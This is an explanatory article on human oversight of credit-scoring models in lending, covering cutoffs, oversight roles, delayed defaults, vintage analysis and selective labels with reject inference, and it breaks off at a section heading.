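# Human oversight of AI in lending decisions: delayed defaults, flawed model features and reversibility

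## How a lending decision is made and where people oversee it

Credit scoring uses an applicant's financial record to predict whether they will repay a loan. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades. Many now also use machine learning, in which software works out the prediction rule from the records of past borrowers. For small loans, the prediction sometimes decides the application with no employee involved. Laws and bank policies commonly require a person to oversee such systems.

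Definitions of oversight vary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Lending often separates monitoring from the power to intervene. An employee with full authority to reverse a decision may have no information that would show it to be wrong, while another who can see from a year of records that a model is failing may have no say over any single loan.

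### From application form to decision

A lender first gathers data. The applicant states income, expenses and existing debts on a form. The lender adds what it already knows, such as the history of the applicant's bank account, and gets a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many businesses. In Germany that company is usually Schufa.

Software then turns the raw data into features, the inputs that the model uses, such as monthly income and the number of past debt collections. Somebody decided how to compute each feature long before the application arrived. For example, they chose how many months of a freelancer's earnings to average and whether a severance payment counts as income.

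The model uses the features to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the applicant will fail to repay as agreed within a set period. The lender defines default in advance, often as being 90 days overdue. In logistic regression, for example, a long-established method, the lender multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total, z. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts z into a probability. An applicant with a total of −2.2 has a 10% probability of default. If a past debt collection carries a weight of 0.7, an otherwise identical applicant with one collection on file has a total of −1.5 and an 18% probability of default.

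The cutoff comes last. It is the probability of default above which the lender rejects applications. Lenders often treat scores near the cutoff as uncertain. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, describes a traffic light on the bank employee's screen. Green means the employee should generally approve the loan, and red means rejection. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the employee then passes the file to a credit risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

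### What a wrong decision costs

Take an invented lender that gains 1,000 on every repaid loan and loses 5,000 on every default. It can go wrong in two ways. A false approval is a loan granted to someone who then defaults, and it costs this lender 5,000. A false rejection is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid, and it costs the lender 1,000 in profit that it never earns. (What the refused applicant loses does not enter the lender's sum.)

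If p is the probability of default, the expected profit on a loan is

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 5,000 = 1,000 − 6,000p

The expected profit is zero when p = 1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000), or 16.7%. One default loses as much as five good loans earn, so the lender breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, and it uses 16.7% as its cutoff. It approves the applicant at 10%, whose loan has an expected profit of 400, and declines the applicant at 18%, whose loan has an expected loss of 80.

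Even with perfect estimates of default risk, a lender will make some false approvals, which are loans that go on to default. Of 100 borrowers who each have a 10% chance of default, about ten will default and cost the lender 50,000, while the other ninety bring in 90,000. The lender gains 40,000 overall, so it was right to lend to all of them. Someone who later reviews one of the ten defaulted loans therefore cannot tell from the default alone whether anyone made a mistake. This calculation depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If borrowers with a stated 10% risk default much more often than that, the lender is applying its cutoff to inaccurate probabilities.

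Suppose the lender sends every applicant with an estimated default risk between 14% and 20% to an analyst. Expected profit per loan in that band ranges from a gain of 160 to a loss of 200. By the model's estimates, the lender's decision matters least for these applicants, so an analyst who only rereads the same numbers adds almost nothing. Review is useful when the analyst learns a fact that the model lacked. If the documents show that an applicant at 18% really belongs among the 5% risks, the expected result of lending changes from a loss of 80 to a gain of 700.

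Under this arrangement, an applicant whom the model wrongly places at 5% or 40% gets an automatic answer, and no analyst reviews the file to catch the error.

### The models in use in 2026

The simplest tool is the scorecard, which gives points for each range of a feature and adds them up. An employee can easily see why an applicant scored badly. This is harder with boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left. According to slides by Cometa on the supervision of lenders, traditional banks generally use scorecards and logistic regression and rely on credit committees for human oversight, while fintech lenders generally use tree-based and other machine-learning models, decide in minutes, and often limit human oversight to escalated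 cases.

Estimates of how common machine learning is in credit decisions depend heavily on what is counted. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of firms had AI for credit risk modelling at pilot stage or beyond. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, stated in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI. That figure covers every use of AI, including fraud detection, meeting minutes and creditworthiness assessment.

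Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, suggest a much lower number for scoring models in production. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the ECB met 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB put those ten at about 67% of the large banks with such systems in production. That implies a total of about 15 banks, out of about 110 in its yearly data collection. Pilots account for part of the gap between this and the Cambridge figure, and the definition of AI may also contribute. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) note in *AI's impact on banking* that it is still unsettled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

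Singh and colleagues report that the 13 banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so a fault stays in a model until someone changes it. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score applicants. The banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. The workshops ran from May to August 2025, and practices may have changed since.

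Language models instead help with tasks surrounding the decision. The EBA lists summarising documents and drafting legal or support texts among their uses in banks. A language model could summarise an applicant's paperwork for the analyst while a separate model produces the probability of default. It would then influence what the human reviewer sees without contributing to the score.

### The people called "human oversight"

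Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, people watch a system's results in aggregate and redesign or retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Their worked examples come from fields such as hiring and medicine, but the distinction applies well to lending.

A loan officer or risk analyst does case review, the oversight of single applications. The reviewer sees the application's score and supporting documents, and can ask the applicant for more. The reviewer's main power is the override, a decision to depart from the model's recommendation on that application. Reviewers cannot change the model's weights or the cutoff, and because they see cases one at a time, it is hard for them to notice a pattern across thousands.

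A model validator independently tests a model's design, data and results, before and during use. The validator sees how closely predicted defaults match actual ones across the whole loan book, and can press for a new version of the model. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, staff in the business units or in risk control can veto new uses of AI. The validator doesn't see the applicants, only their data, in which a couple living on a severance payment appear as two people with no income.

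Management, often a risk committee, sits above both. It sets the cutoff and the width of the yellow band, and it decides who may override. In the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, management also set the rules that the recommendation system follows. A committee has wide power to make changes, but its knowledge is mostly second-hand because it works from reports that others prepare.

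External auditors, the financial supervisor BaFin and the ECB examine German banks at intervals. They can ask for files and model documents and press the bank to correct weaknesses, but they arrive after the lending decisions and look more at how the bank works than at who got a loan. Internal auditors do similar work, checking staffing levels, compliance and the introduction of new products.

Finally, the applicant knows the facts of the case better than anyone at the bank, but usually knows the least about the model. Applicants who learn of a wrong entry can have it corrected, and they can contest a rejection where the law or the bank allows it. The bank learns only of mistaken rejections this way, because people hardly ever complain about getting a loan they should have been refused.

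Banks use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Nine banks answered the ECB's question on whether a human was in the loop for credit scoring. Four said AI supports the decision but doesn't make it, one said staff manually review the AI's decisions, one said there was no human in the loop, and three chose "other". In some cases, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

Nobody in this list sees both the single case and the overall pattern, so effective oversight depends heavily on whether they share information. An analyst who has overridden the system for twenty parents on leave has probably found something the model handles badly, but the model will change only if somebody counts those overrides and tells the people who maintain it. The ECB lists this kind of feedback to the model from the experts who act on AI outputs among "emerging practices", which suggests that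 it is not yet routine.

### Human judgement in German consumer lending

Züger and colleagues give the fullest account of how these people work. They studied consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany, starting with a literature search and a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. They then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of Schufa and BaFin. After each round, the researchers revised a model of the whole process, with its people, software and lines of responsibility, and used it to work out what influences the human decision.

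The researchers found many people in several connected loops, where they had expected one person facing one machine recommendation. The front-desk advisor and the risk analyst were closest to the decision. To describe what these two do, the researchers started from a list of nine roles by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The advisor fits the "interface" role because advisors help customers enter their finances correctly, and input errors are a common reason applications fail.

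Two kinds of human involvement did not fit the list. The first was the yellow light, where the system works normally but hands the application to a person because its result is uncertain. The "resilience" role described by Crootof and her co-authors covers only a human taking over when a system breaks down, so Züger and colleagues propose widening it to include this case. The second was what they call special-case handling, in which an employee recognises that the system can't process an application properly and takes it out of the automated path. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that went through after a colleague suggested doing everything manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance offer ten months before his pension was due to start. The severance money easily covered the gap, but the rating system classed him as having no income.

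The limits of this freedom are less clear. *Crediting Humans* reports that staff can deviate from recommendations or bypass the system in special circumstances. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a later summary by HIIG, the researchers' institute in Berlin, adds that front-desk employees have no authority to decide where the data are clear, and decide only in exceptional cases. An advisor who thinks a red light is wrong must therefore first argue that the case is exceptional.

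Discretion also works against applicants. One advisor said some colleagues in the credit department refuse customers from a particular industry because the bank once had a default there. A single default is weak evidence about a whole industry, and a model trained on thousands of loans would give it very little weight.

Züger and colleagues list seven human and seven technical factors that affect how well reviewers perform. One is how well staff understand the system, which many understood poorly. Employees who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed if-then rules and involved no machine learning. HIIG warns that such confusion can lead people to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

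An employee whose bonus depends on lending volume has reason to take more risk than one whose forecasts the bank checks for accuracy. Fear of consequences can also make people less willing to depart from the recommendation. At the invented lender, an analyst who is held responsible for every default but never for turning away a good customer would have good reason to start refusing applicants whose risk of default is well below 16.7%.

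On the technical side, oversight depends heavily on whether the system shows how it reached its recommendation, whether its supervisors know enough to check it, and whether anyone records its mistakes and learns from them.

The study provides good evidence of what the jobs consist of but weak evidence of how well people do them. Lenders' employees have some reason to describe their own judgement as indispensable, and the researchers did not count overrides or compare the repayment of loans approved by hand with the rest. Other kinds of study are needed to determine whether review improves results. The German systems were also rule-based, so the findings should be applied to boosted trees with caution. A reviewer who misreads a list of if-then rules is unlikely to find several hundred trees easier to interpret.

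One of the researchers' worries is the online application form, which has fixed fields and, as one banker complained, no free-text box for explaining an unusual situation. In a branch, the advisor notices the problem and works around it. If lenders move applications online and withdraw that help, the applicant becomes the last person to handle the data before it reaches the model, usually without knowing which entries matter.

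## Delayed defaults: how long an error stays invisible

A lender learns whether it should have approved a loan by waiting to see if the borrower repays. Suppose the invented lender switches to a new model in January, and 12% of the borrowers to whom the model gives a 10% chance of default actually default. The expected profit on each of these loans is then 280 instead of 400. Nothing looks wrong in January or February, because borrowers usually owe their first instalment after a month. If the lender defines default as 90 days overdue, it can't record a default until about four months after the loan.

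### The performance window

A lender must eventually classify each loan as good or bad, so it sets a performance window, the time after granting a loan during which it counts defaults, often 12 to 24 months. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the credit-card manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. The chapter's text dates from 2007. With a 24-month window, a borrower who stops paying in month 25 counts as good.

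A longer window for observing defaults catches more of them but delays the results, and by the time it closes, the lender's products and customers may have changed.

The window also makes every new model somewhat out of date. Developers can fit a model only to loans with a known outcome, so with a 24-month window even the newest loans in the data are two years old when the model goes live. The FDIC puts the usual minimum sample at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. At a default rate of 10%, a lender has to wait for about 10,000 loans to mature before it has 1,000 bad ones.

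### Why recent loans look too good

Lenders group loans by the month or quarter they were granted and call each group a vintage. For each vintage, they plot the share of loans in default against the months since the loans began. Experian's *Using maturation curves in early lifecyle treatment strategy, Part 1* describes the resulting line, called a maturation curve, as a way to find vintages that are doing worse than average. In Part 2, a consultant recalls a lender whose teams were blaming one another for losses above budget. The curves showed that the loans from two months of each year were going bad much faster than the rest.

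Without grouping by vintage, new loans lower the average default rate. Suppose that in each vintage, no loans have defaulted after three months, 2% have after six, 6% after nine and 12% after twelve. The table shows year-end results for a lender that grants the same number of loans every quarter and for one that doubles the number each quarter.

| Age of loans | In default so far | Steady lender: loans (defaults) | Growing lender: loans (defaults) |
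|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12% | 1,000 (120) | 1,000 (120) |
| 9 months | 6% | 1,000 (60) | 2,000 (120) |
| 6 months | 2% | 1,000 (20) | 4,000 (80) |
| 3 months | 0% | 1,000 (0) | 8,000 (0) |
| All loans | | 4,000 (200), or 5.0% | 15,000 (320), or 2.1% |

Both lenders make equally risky loans, and 12% of each vintage will default within a year, but the growing lender reports less than half the default rate of the steady one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank supervisor, warned in a report on its main concerns across credit markets that rapid growth "can sometimes mask early signs of weakening credit quality". The passage, quoted by the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, was about car loans.

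One remedy is to compare losses with loan balances from an earlier period. The FDIC's *Portfolio Management* (2024) describes a "lag ratio" for credit cards, which divides the net losses of the last three quarters by the overdue balances of three quarters ago. New accounts aren't included in the denominator, so growth can't dilute the ratio.

### Credit cards, personal loans and mortgages

A credit card has no final instalment, and a customer may leave it unused for a year and then borrow up to the limit in a month. Much of the performance window can therefore pass before there is any debt to default on. Low minimum payments add to the delay. According to the FDIC, competition led US card issuers to lower their minimum payments, sometimes below the interest and fees due. Customers making these smaller payments could pay on time every month while their debt grew, which made the lenders' loans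 look less risky than they were. US rules require a bank to write off a card balance once it is 180 days overdue, compared with 120 days for a fixed-term loan.

A three-year personal loan is easier to judge because the borrower owes the same instalment each month, and a borrower in trouble soon misses one. A 12-month window still covers only a third of the term. Later defaults tend to cost the lender less, since the borrower has already repaid part of the loan.

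A 24-month window covers one-fifteenth of a 30-year mortgage. Repayment also depends on the price of the house, which neither the borrower nor the lender controls. An owner who can't keep up with payments may be able to sell and clear the debt while prices are rising, but may default if they fall. Two years of good repayment can therefore reflect a strong housing market more than sound lending.

### How many loans it takes to notice

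Even after the window closes, the lender has to separate a real error from bad luck. If p₀ is the default rate that the model predicts and p₁ is the true one, the number of matured loans needed is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, so a correct model would fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching the error if it is there, which is called the test's power. For a predicted rate of 10% and a true rate of 12%, the top of the fraction is (0.588 + 0.273)², or 0.741, and the bottom is 0.02², or 0.0004. The test therefore needs about 1,850 loans.

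If detecting an error takes about 1,860 loans, a reviewer who approves 20 a week needs about 93 weeks to grant them and another 12 months for the last of them to mature, or about two years and nine months in all. Small errors take far longer to detect than large ones, because halving the gap in default rates roughly quadruples the number of loans needed to detect it.

| True default rate (model predicts 10%) | Matured loans needed | Weeks to grant them at 20 a week | Total wait with a 12-month window |
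|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 | 363 | 8 years |
| 12% | 1,850 | 93 | 2 years 9 months |
| 15% | 320 | 16 | 1 year 4 months |
| 20% | 86 | 5 | 1 year 1 month |

A hundred loans provide almost no evidence about the smaller gaps. If a model predicts a 10% default rate and the true rate is 12%, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten or fewer of the hundred will default, which would make the model look accurate or even too cautious. VantageScore (2022), a US credit-scoring company, presented a specification for estimating default probabilities that requires at least 1,200 loans. Even a simple random sample of that size would detect this gap only about 63% of the time.

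Reviewers must wait even longer to learn whether their overrides are any good. If two of the 20 weekly approvals are overrides, establishing a gap of this size among the overrides alone would take nearly 18 years of lending.

Pooling loans across reviewers shortens the time needed to collect enough of them, but not the 12 months they take to mature. If the invented lender has 25 such reviewers, it grants 500 loans a week and reaches 1,850 in under four weeks. A model validator with access to the whole loan book can therefore find in 13 months what would take one reviewer almost three years. In those 13 months, the lender grants about 28,000 loans and, if the same error affects all of them, loses about 3.4 million in expected profit.

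The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently. When a large local employer closes, many of them default together, and the lender needs more loans than the formula gives.

### What delay does to a loan officer's judgement

Experienced loan officers often trust their feel for an applicant. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such intuitions deserve trust. The two psychologists came from opposing camps, Kahneman known for research on errors of judgement and Klein for studies of skilled professionals such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence isn't evidence that an intuition is sound, because people feel just as sure of intuitions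 that come from no skill. In the handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise hold that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task.

Lending gives officers weak cues and late, incomplete feedback. Most applicants with a worrying feature still repay. Feedback on an approval arrives months later, and refused applicants provide none. By the time an officer hears in November that a borrower approved in March has defaulted, the officer has approved about 700 other loans and may barely remember the interview. A single default also doesn't show whether the officer misjudged the borrower.

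Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of a task that an algorithm should do. They argue that defaults are rare and hard to predict, and that a formula applies weak cues more consistently than a person does. They also want people to keep monitoring the algorithm, but warn that operators grow passive once a machine is in charge.

They also argue that a professional can be expert at some tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". A loan officer who suspects that a payslip is forged can ring the employer and find out by the afternoon. An advisor who spots a mistyped income sees the correction at once. Officers can become good at both tasks. But success at checking documents could make them confident about predicting defaults, which they have had much less chance to learn.

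### Correcting the wrong thing

Delay also makes it harder to work out which part of a decision went wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide and got a final score when the game ended. The researchers analysed data from 26 of the 30 participants, each of whom played six games.

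Neither adviser was fully reliable. The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them early and together, so after a bad game it usually helped to stop following that advice.

Many players changed their attack instead. Among those who kept the same defence from one game to the next, early attackers often switched to attacking late after a bad result, and did so much less often after a good one (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). Parakh and Feigh also found that players became more defensive overall after games that ended at −4 or below, compared with games that ended at +4 or above (p = 0.043). The difference was not significant with a looser definition of good and bad games (p = 0.135).

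The experiment is suggestive at best. It had no comparison group with immediate feedback, so it can't show that the delay caused the mistakes. Players could also see a running score during the game. The researchers inferred what players blamed from what they changed, without analysing the questionnaires in which players explained their thinking. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games. Still, players had at most seven minutes of decisions to look back on, whereas a loan officer has to look back a year, and the possible causes include the model, the credit bureau's data, the documents and the economy. The German bank staff who turned away a whole industry after one default may have made the same kind of mistake.

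### The default models that failed on US subprime mortgages

Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using algorithms, one of which is that the world is unlikely to change in ways that make the formula obsolete. Such a change did happen with US subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) traces how default models went wrong on these loans.

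Lenders began selling more of the loans they made. In 1997 they securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages, bundling the loans and selling them to investors. By 2006 the share was almost 85%. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is safe or the house valuation inflated. Investors can't verify such "soft" information and so won't pay for it, which leaves a lender that plans to sell with little reason to collect it. Borrowers with the same credit score became riskier over the years because lenders had stopped screening out the ones who looked fine only on paper. The 2015 version by Rajan and colleagues adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the characteristics investors saw, even when other facts suggested a worse borrower.

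Interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the price of the house) explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within 24 months on loans from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. For 2006 loans, the average shortfall was 25.5 percentage points, even though the data stopped in May 2008, before many of those loans had reached 24 months. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, where soft information should matter most. In a similar test on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation became dominant,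 the average error was close to zero.

Refitting the model every year on all earlier loans helped only in part, leaving a shortfall of 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 points for 2006 loans. Even these figures overstate how well refitting would have worked at the time, because they rely on the 24-month record of loans made as late as 2005, which nobody had until the end of 2007. A lender setting prices in January 2006 had complete results only for loans made in about 2003 or earlier.

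The industry had enough loans to tell 6% from 13.9%, which by the formula above would have taken fewer than 100 matured loans, but it had to wait for them to mature and then accept the results. The two-year results for 2004 loans came in during 2006. An index tied to the safest-rated subprime securities began to fall in July 2007 and lost about 45% in eight months. In November 2007 the rating agency S&P raised the defaults its model predicted for loans without documentation by about 60%, although Rajan and colleagues' model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made in 2001.

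Lost soft information is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers had only market-wide totals for securitisation, not figures for each lender, and much else changed in those years. Default models have also failed in periods with hardly any private securitisation. For oversight, the cause matters less than the timing. The people in charge of these models had years of reassuring results from conditions that no longer held.

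### Can early signals shorten the wait?

Lenders can look for warning signs before a borrower defaults, such as a missed first payment. Credit cards provide many more of these signs. The FDIC's 2007 manual lists things to monitor, including updated credit scores, how much of their limit customers are using, and whether they make only the minimum payment. Many issuers were already updating scores monthly or quarterly when the manual appeared.

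Some lending errors show up early. A borrower who never makes a single payment may well have lied on the application or been unable to afford the loan from the start, and the lender finds out within weeks. Large errors can also show early. Experian's *Vintage Analysis Recent Findings* compared mortgages by year of origination and found that the share at least 30 days overdue rose almost immediately for loans made in 2005, 2006 and 2007. It came close to 10% or passed it, while for 2002 and 2003 loans it had barely reached 5% after six or seven years. Anyone comparing loans at the same age could have seen that something was wrong with the later ones well before they were 24 months old.

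Smaller errors are harder to catch this way, because the earliest signals are rare. Suppose 2% of the invented lender's borrowers normally miss their first payment, and the faulty model raises that to 2.4%, the same proportional increase as from 10% to 12%. By the formula, detecting this increase takes about 10,200 loans. The whole lender grants that many in 20 weeks, so it could detect the problem in about half a year instead of 13 months. The single reviewer would need almost ten years. A more common signal, such as any payment 30 days late in the first six months, takes fewer loans to measure, but many of those borrowers catch up and never default.

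Some errors don't show up in early repayments. If the model gives too little weight to insecure jobs, the extra defaults come when people lose those jobs, perhaps in month nine or month twenty. Until then, they pay like everyone else. Customers can also stay up to date by borrowing more, so the FDIC tells banks to look for people who rely on their credit line to keep the account current. Subprime investors could typically return a loan that defaulted within three months, but they bore the loss on later defaults.

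Banks can also use benchmarking, which compares a model's estimates with those from another model or data source before any outcomes arrive. The FDIC recommends it as an earlier check, and notes that a disagreement doesn't prove the bank's own model wrong. Two models can also agree when both are wrong. The rating agencies' mortgage models all relied on hard information such as credit scores, so a lender that compared them would probably have found little to worry about.

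The economy complicates all of these signals. If missed payments rise this spring, the model may be approving worse borrowers, or employers may be laying people off. *Vintage Analysis 101* (Kent, 2009) points out that comparing vintages can reveal outside influences such as house prices as well as changes in lending standards. A downturn tends to hit all vintages at the same date, whereas a faulty model affects only the loans made since its launch. This comparison helps but can't fully separate the causes, because a loan's age is today's date minus the date of the loan. A vintage that has many missed payments at nine months may contain worse borrowers, or it may have reached that age during a downturn.

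Rajan and colleagues gave their yearly refitted model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The shortfall fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans, but hardly changed for loans from 2001 to 2004. Falling prices therefore accounted for much of the error for 2005 and 2006 loans, but a lender that blamed the housing market for all of it would have kept a faulty model.

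A good economy, by contrast, can hide risky lending. Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC* reported on an industry event after the third quarter of 2014, where an OCC official named Benhart said that strong growth and low monthly payments had obscured the risks building up in car loans. Lenders had been lengthening repayment terms, and the share of new-car loans with terms of 73 to 84 months had doubled in two years to 24%. Longer terms make each instalment easier to pay, so a loan's early record looks better whether or not the borrower can afford the car.

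The FDIC advises lenders to consider leaving a model alone if borrowers' behaviour has shifted only slightly and will probably shift back. If the shift is large and likely to last, it advises changing the model, the cutoff or the target market. Lenders have to judge how long a shift will last while the loans that would provide the evidence are still maturing.

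## Missing outcomes: why wrong rejections are rarely discovered

A lender eventually learns how its approved loans turned out, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because it made no loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty for decisions in general. A label is a recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a model, and labels are selective when they exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases the defendant. The recorded outcomes therefore don't come from a random sample of defendants.

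Waiting solves the problem of delayed outcomes but not the problem of selective labels. By next March, the hypothetical lender will know how this March's loans performed, but it still won't know whether the applicants it rejected this March would have repaid. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that anyone testing a new system has the same problem, because the test data come from the decision process that the new system would change.

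Lenders discover a few wrong rejections, for instance when an applicant appeals and wins. These cases are a poor measure of how often the model is wrong, because applicants who appeal are not typical of everyone refused.

### The larger loss is the hidden one

Suppose a flaw in one feature makes the invented lender's model predict a 20% risk for 1,000 applicants whose true risk is 10%. The cutoff is 16.7%, so the lender rejects them all. If it had lent to them, 900 would have repaid, earning it 900,000, and 100 would have defaulted, costing it 500,000. The flaw therefore costs the lender 400,000 in profit. Because it made none of these loans, it has no repayment records from them that could reveal the error.

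Rejecting these applicants may even improve the lender's figures. If its other 9,000 loans default at a rate of 8%, lending to these applicants would have raised the overall rate to 8.2%. A risk committee reading the annual report would see the 8% rate and a slightly safer loan book.

With the flaw reversed, the model predicts a 10% default risk for 1,000 applicants whose true risk is 20%. The lender approves them all and loses 200,000. About 200 default, where the model predicted 100. By the formula in the previous section, 86 matured loans are usually enough to detect a gap of that size, and the lender has 1,000. A model validator will find the problem by the time the performance window closes.

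Oversight therefore catches wrong approvals, which cost half as much as the wrong rejections it misses. This also pushes the lender toward stricter standards over time. If validators can only find groups that default more than predicted, nearly every correction they ask for will tighten the standards, and nothing in the loan records will prompt them to loosen them.

### Retraining on approved loans

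Lenders retrain their models on newer loans partly to correct old mistakes. Retraining corrects underestimates of default risk, but not overestimates.

Suppose the model's original data include 20 freelancers from an unusual trade, four of whom defaulted. Their true default risk is 10%, so two defaults would be expected, but four or more would default by chance about 13% of the time. If the model uses the observed default rate as its estimate, it puts the risk for freelancers in that trade at 20%, and the lender stops lending to them. A year later, the lender retrains the model on the old loans plus thousands of new ones. None of the new loans went to these freelancers, so the new model still estimates their risk at 20%.

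Suppose members of another trade have a true default risk of 20%, but only two of the first 20 borrowers defaulted. (Two or fewer would default about 21% of the time.) The model estimates their risk at 10%, so the lender approves 1,000 more, and 200 default. The model is then retrained on all 1,020 loans, of which 202 defaulted, and its estimate rises to 19.8%, which corrects the error.

In practice, some freelancers may be approved because the rest of their application is excellent, and their good repayment would gradually lower the estimate of freelancers' default risk. If the lender eventually drops its oldest loans from the data, it has no record of freelancers, and someone must decide manually how to treat them. If the software computes a feature incorrectly, refitting the model's weights does not correct that computation.

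*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated this feedback loop with artificial applicants whose true outcomes were all known. In each of 500 rounds, the simulated lender scored a new batch of applicants for risk, approved those below a cutoff, saw only their outcomes and retrained its model on all its loans so far. The model improved as loans accumulated, but the applicants it ranked safest still defaulted about six percentage points more often, on average, than those ranked safest by a model trained on all applicants, including the rejected ones.

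When the researchers tested the simulated lender's model on previously approved loans, as lenders normally do, the bad rate was about 1.4%. On new applicants it was about 21%, but the lender would not have known this from the usual test.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference is the usual name for methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, set out a version called extrapolation, which goes as follows:

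1. The lender fits a model to its funded loans, relating default to the recorded features.
2. It applies that model to every applicant without a loan and gets an estimated probability of default for each.
3. It combines the two groups, with real outcomes for the borrowers and estimates for everyone else.
4. It trains and tests a new model on the combined data.

The procedure rests mainly on the assumption that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features repay at the same rate. Coston and her co-authors also require every kind of applicant to have had some chance of a loan. A lender with a strict cutoff violates this condition. If the invented lender automatically refuses everyone above 16.7%, it has no borrowers who resemble the people it refused, so the model in step 1 has to extrapolate from safer applicants to riskier ones.

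How well a model extrapolates to rejected applicants depends on its type. A logistic regression continues its trend beyond the data, but a tree-based model can't. This is one reason Kozodoi and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the missing outcomes, even though they scored new applicants with boosted trees. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail on selective labels even if decision-makers used no information missing from the data.

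Extrapolation would not help the freelancers either. Step 1 uses the same 20 loans, so step 2 gives each refused freelancer a 20% risk. If 1,000 freelancers have been refused, the combined data contain the equivalent of 200 extra defaults that never happened. The 20% default rate then appears to be based on 1,020 loans, although it came from bad luck in 20.

### When overrides break the assumption

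Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded features and an average default risk of 18%. The hypothetical lender sends them to an analyst, who reads their documents and can tell that 50 have an 8% risk and the other 50 have a 28% risk. The analyst approves the safer half. A year later, about 8% of those 50 loans have defaulted, and reject inference assigns the same 8% risk to the 50 refused applicants, whose actual risk was 28%.

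A lender that believed this estimate might drop the manual review and approve everyone of this kind. It would expect to earn 520 on each applicant from the refused half but would lose 680. The record is misleading because the analyst judged well and refused the riskier applicants. If the analyst had refused people at random, the refused would be no riskier than the approved, and the record would not have this bias.

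Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who turn down an applicant over a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, when the scorecard doesn't include such judgments. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) covers the general case, in which people decide using factors that the model can't use. The simplest remedy is to record the analyst's reason for each override as a feature in the data, so that applicants with the same recorded features are more likely to be alike.

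When the reasons are lost, a lender can still estimate how much they might matter. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods that give a range for a model's performance, based on how much hidden information might have influenced the approvals. In the example above, the lender might assume that the refused half are between one and four times as risky as the approved half. Their default rate would then be between 8% and 32%, and the average result of lending to them would be between a gain of 520 and a loss of 920 per loan. Because that range includes both gains and losses, the lender can't tell from the loan records whether lending to them would be profitable.

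### Tests on real loan data

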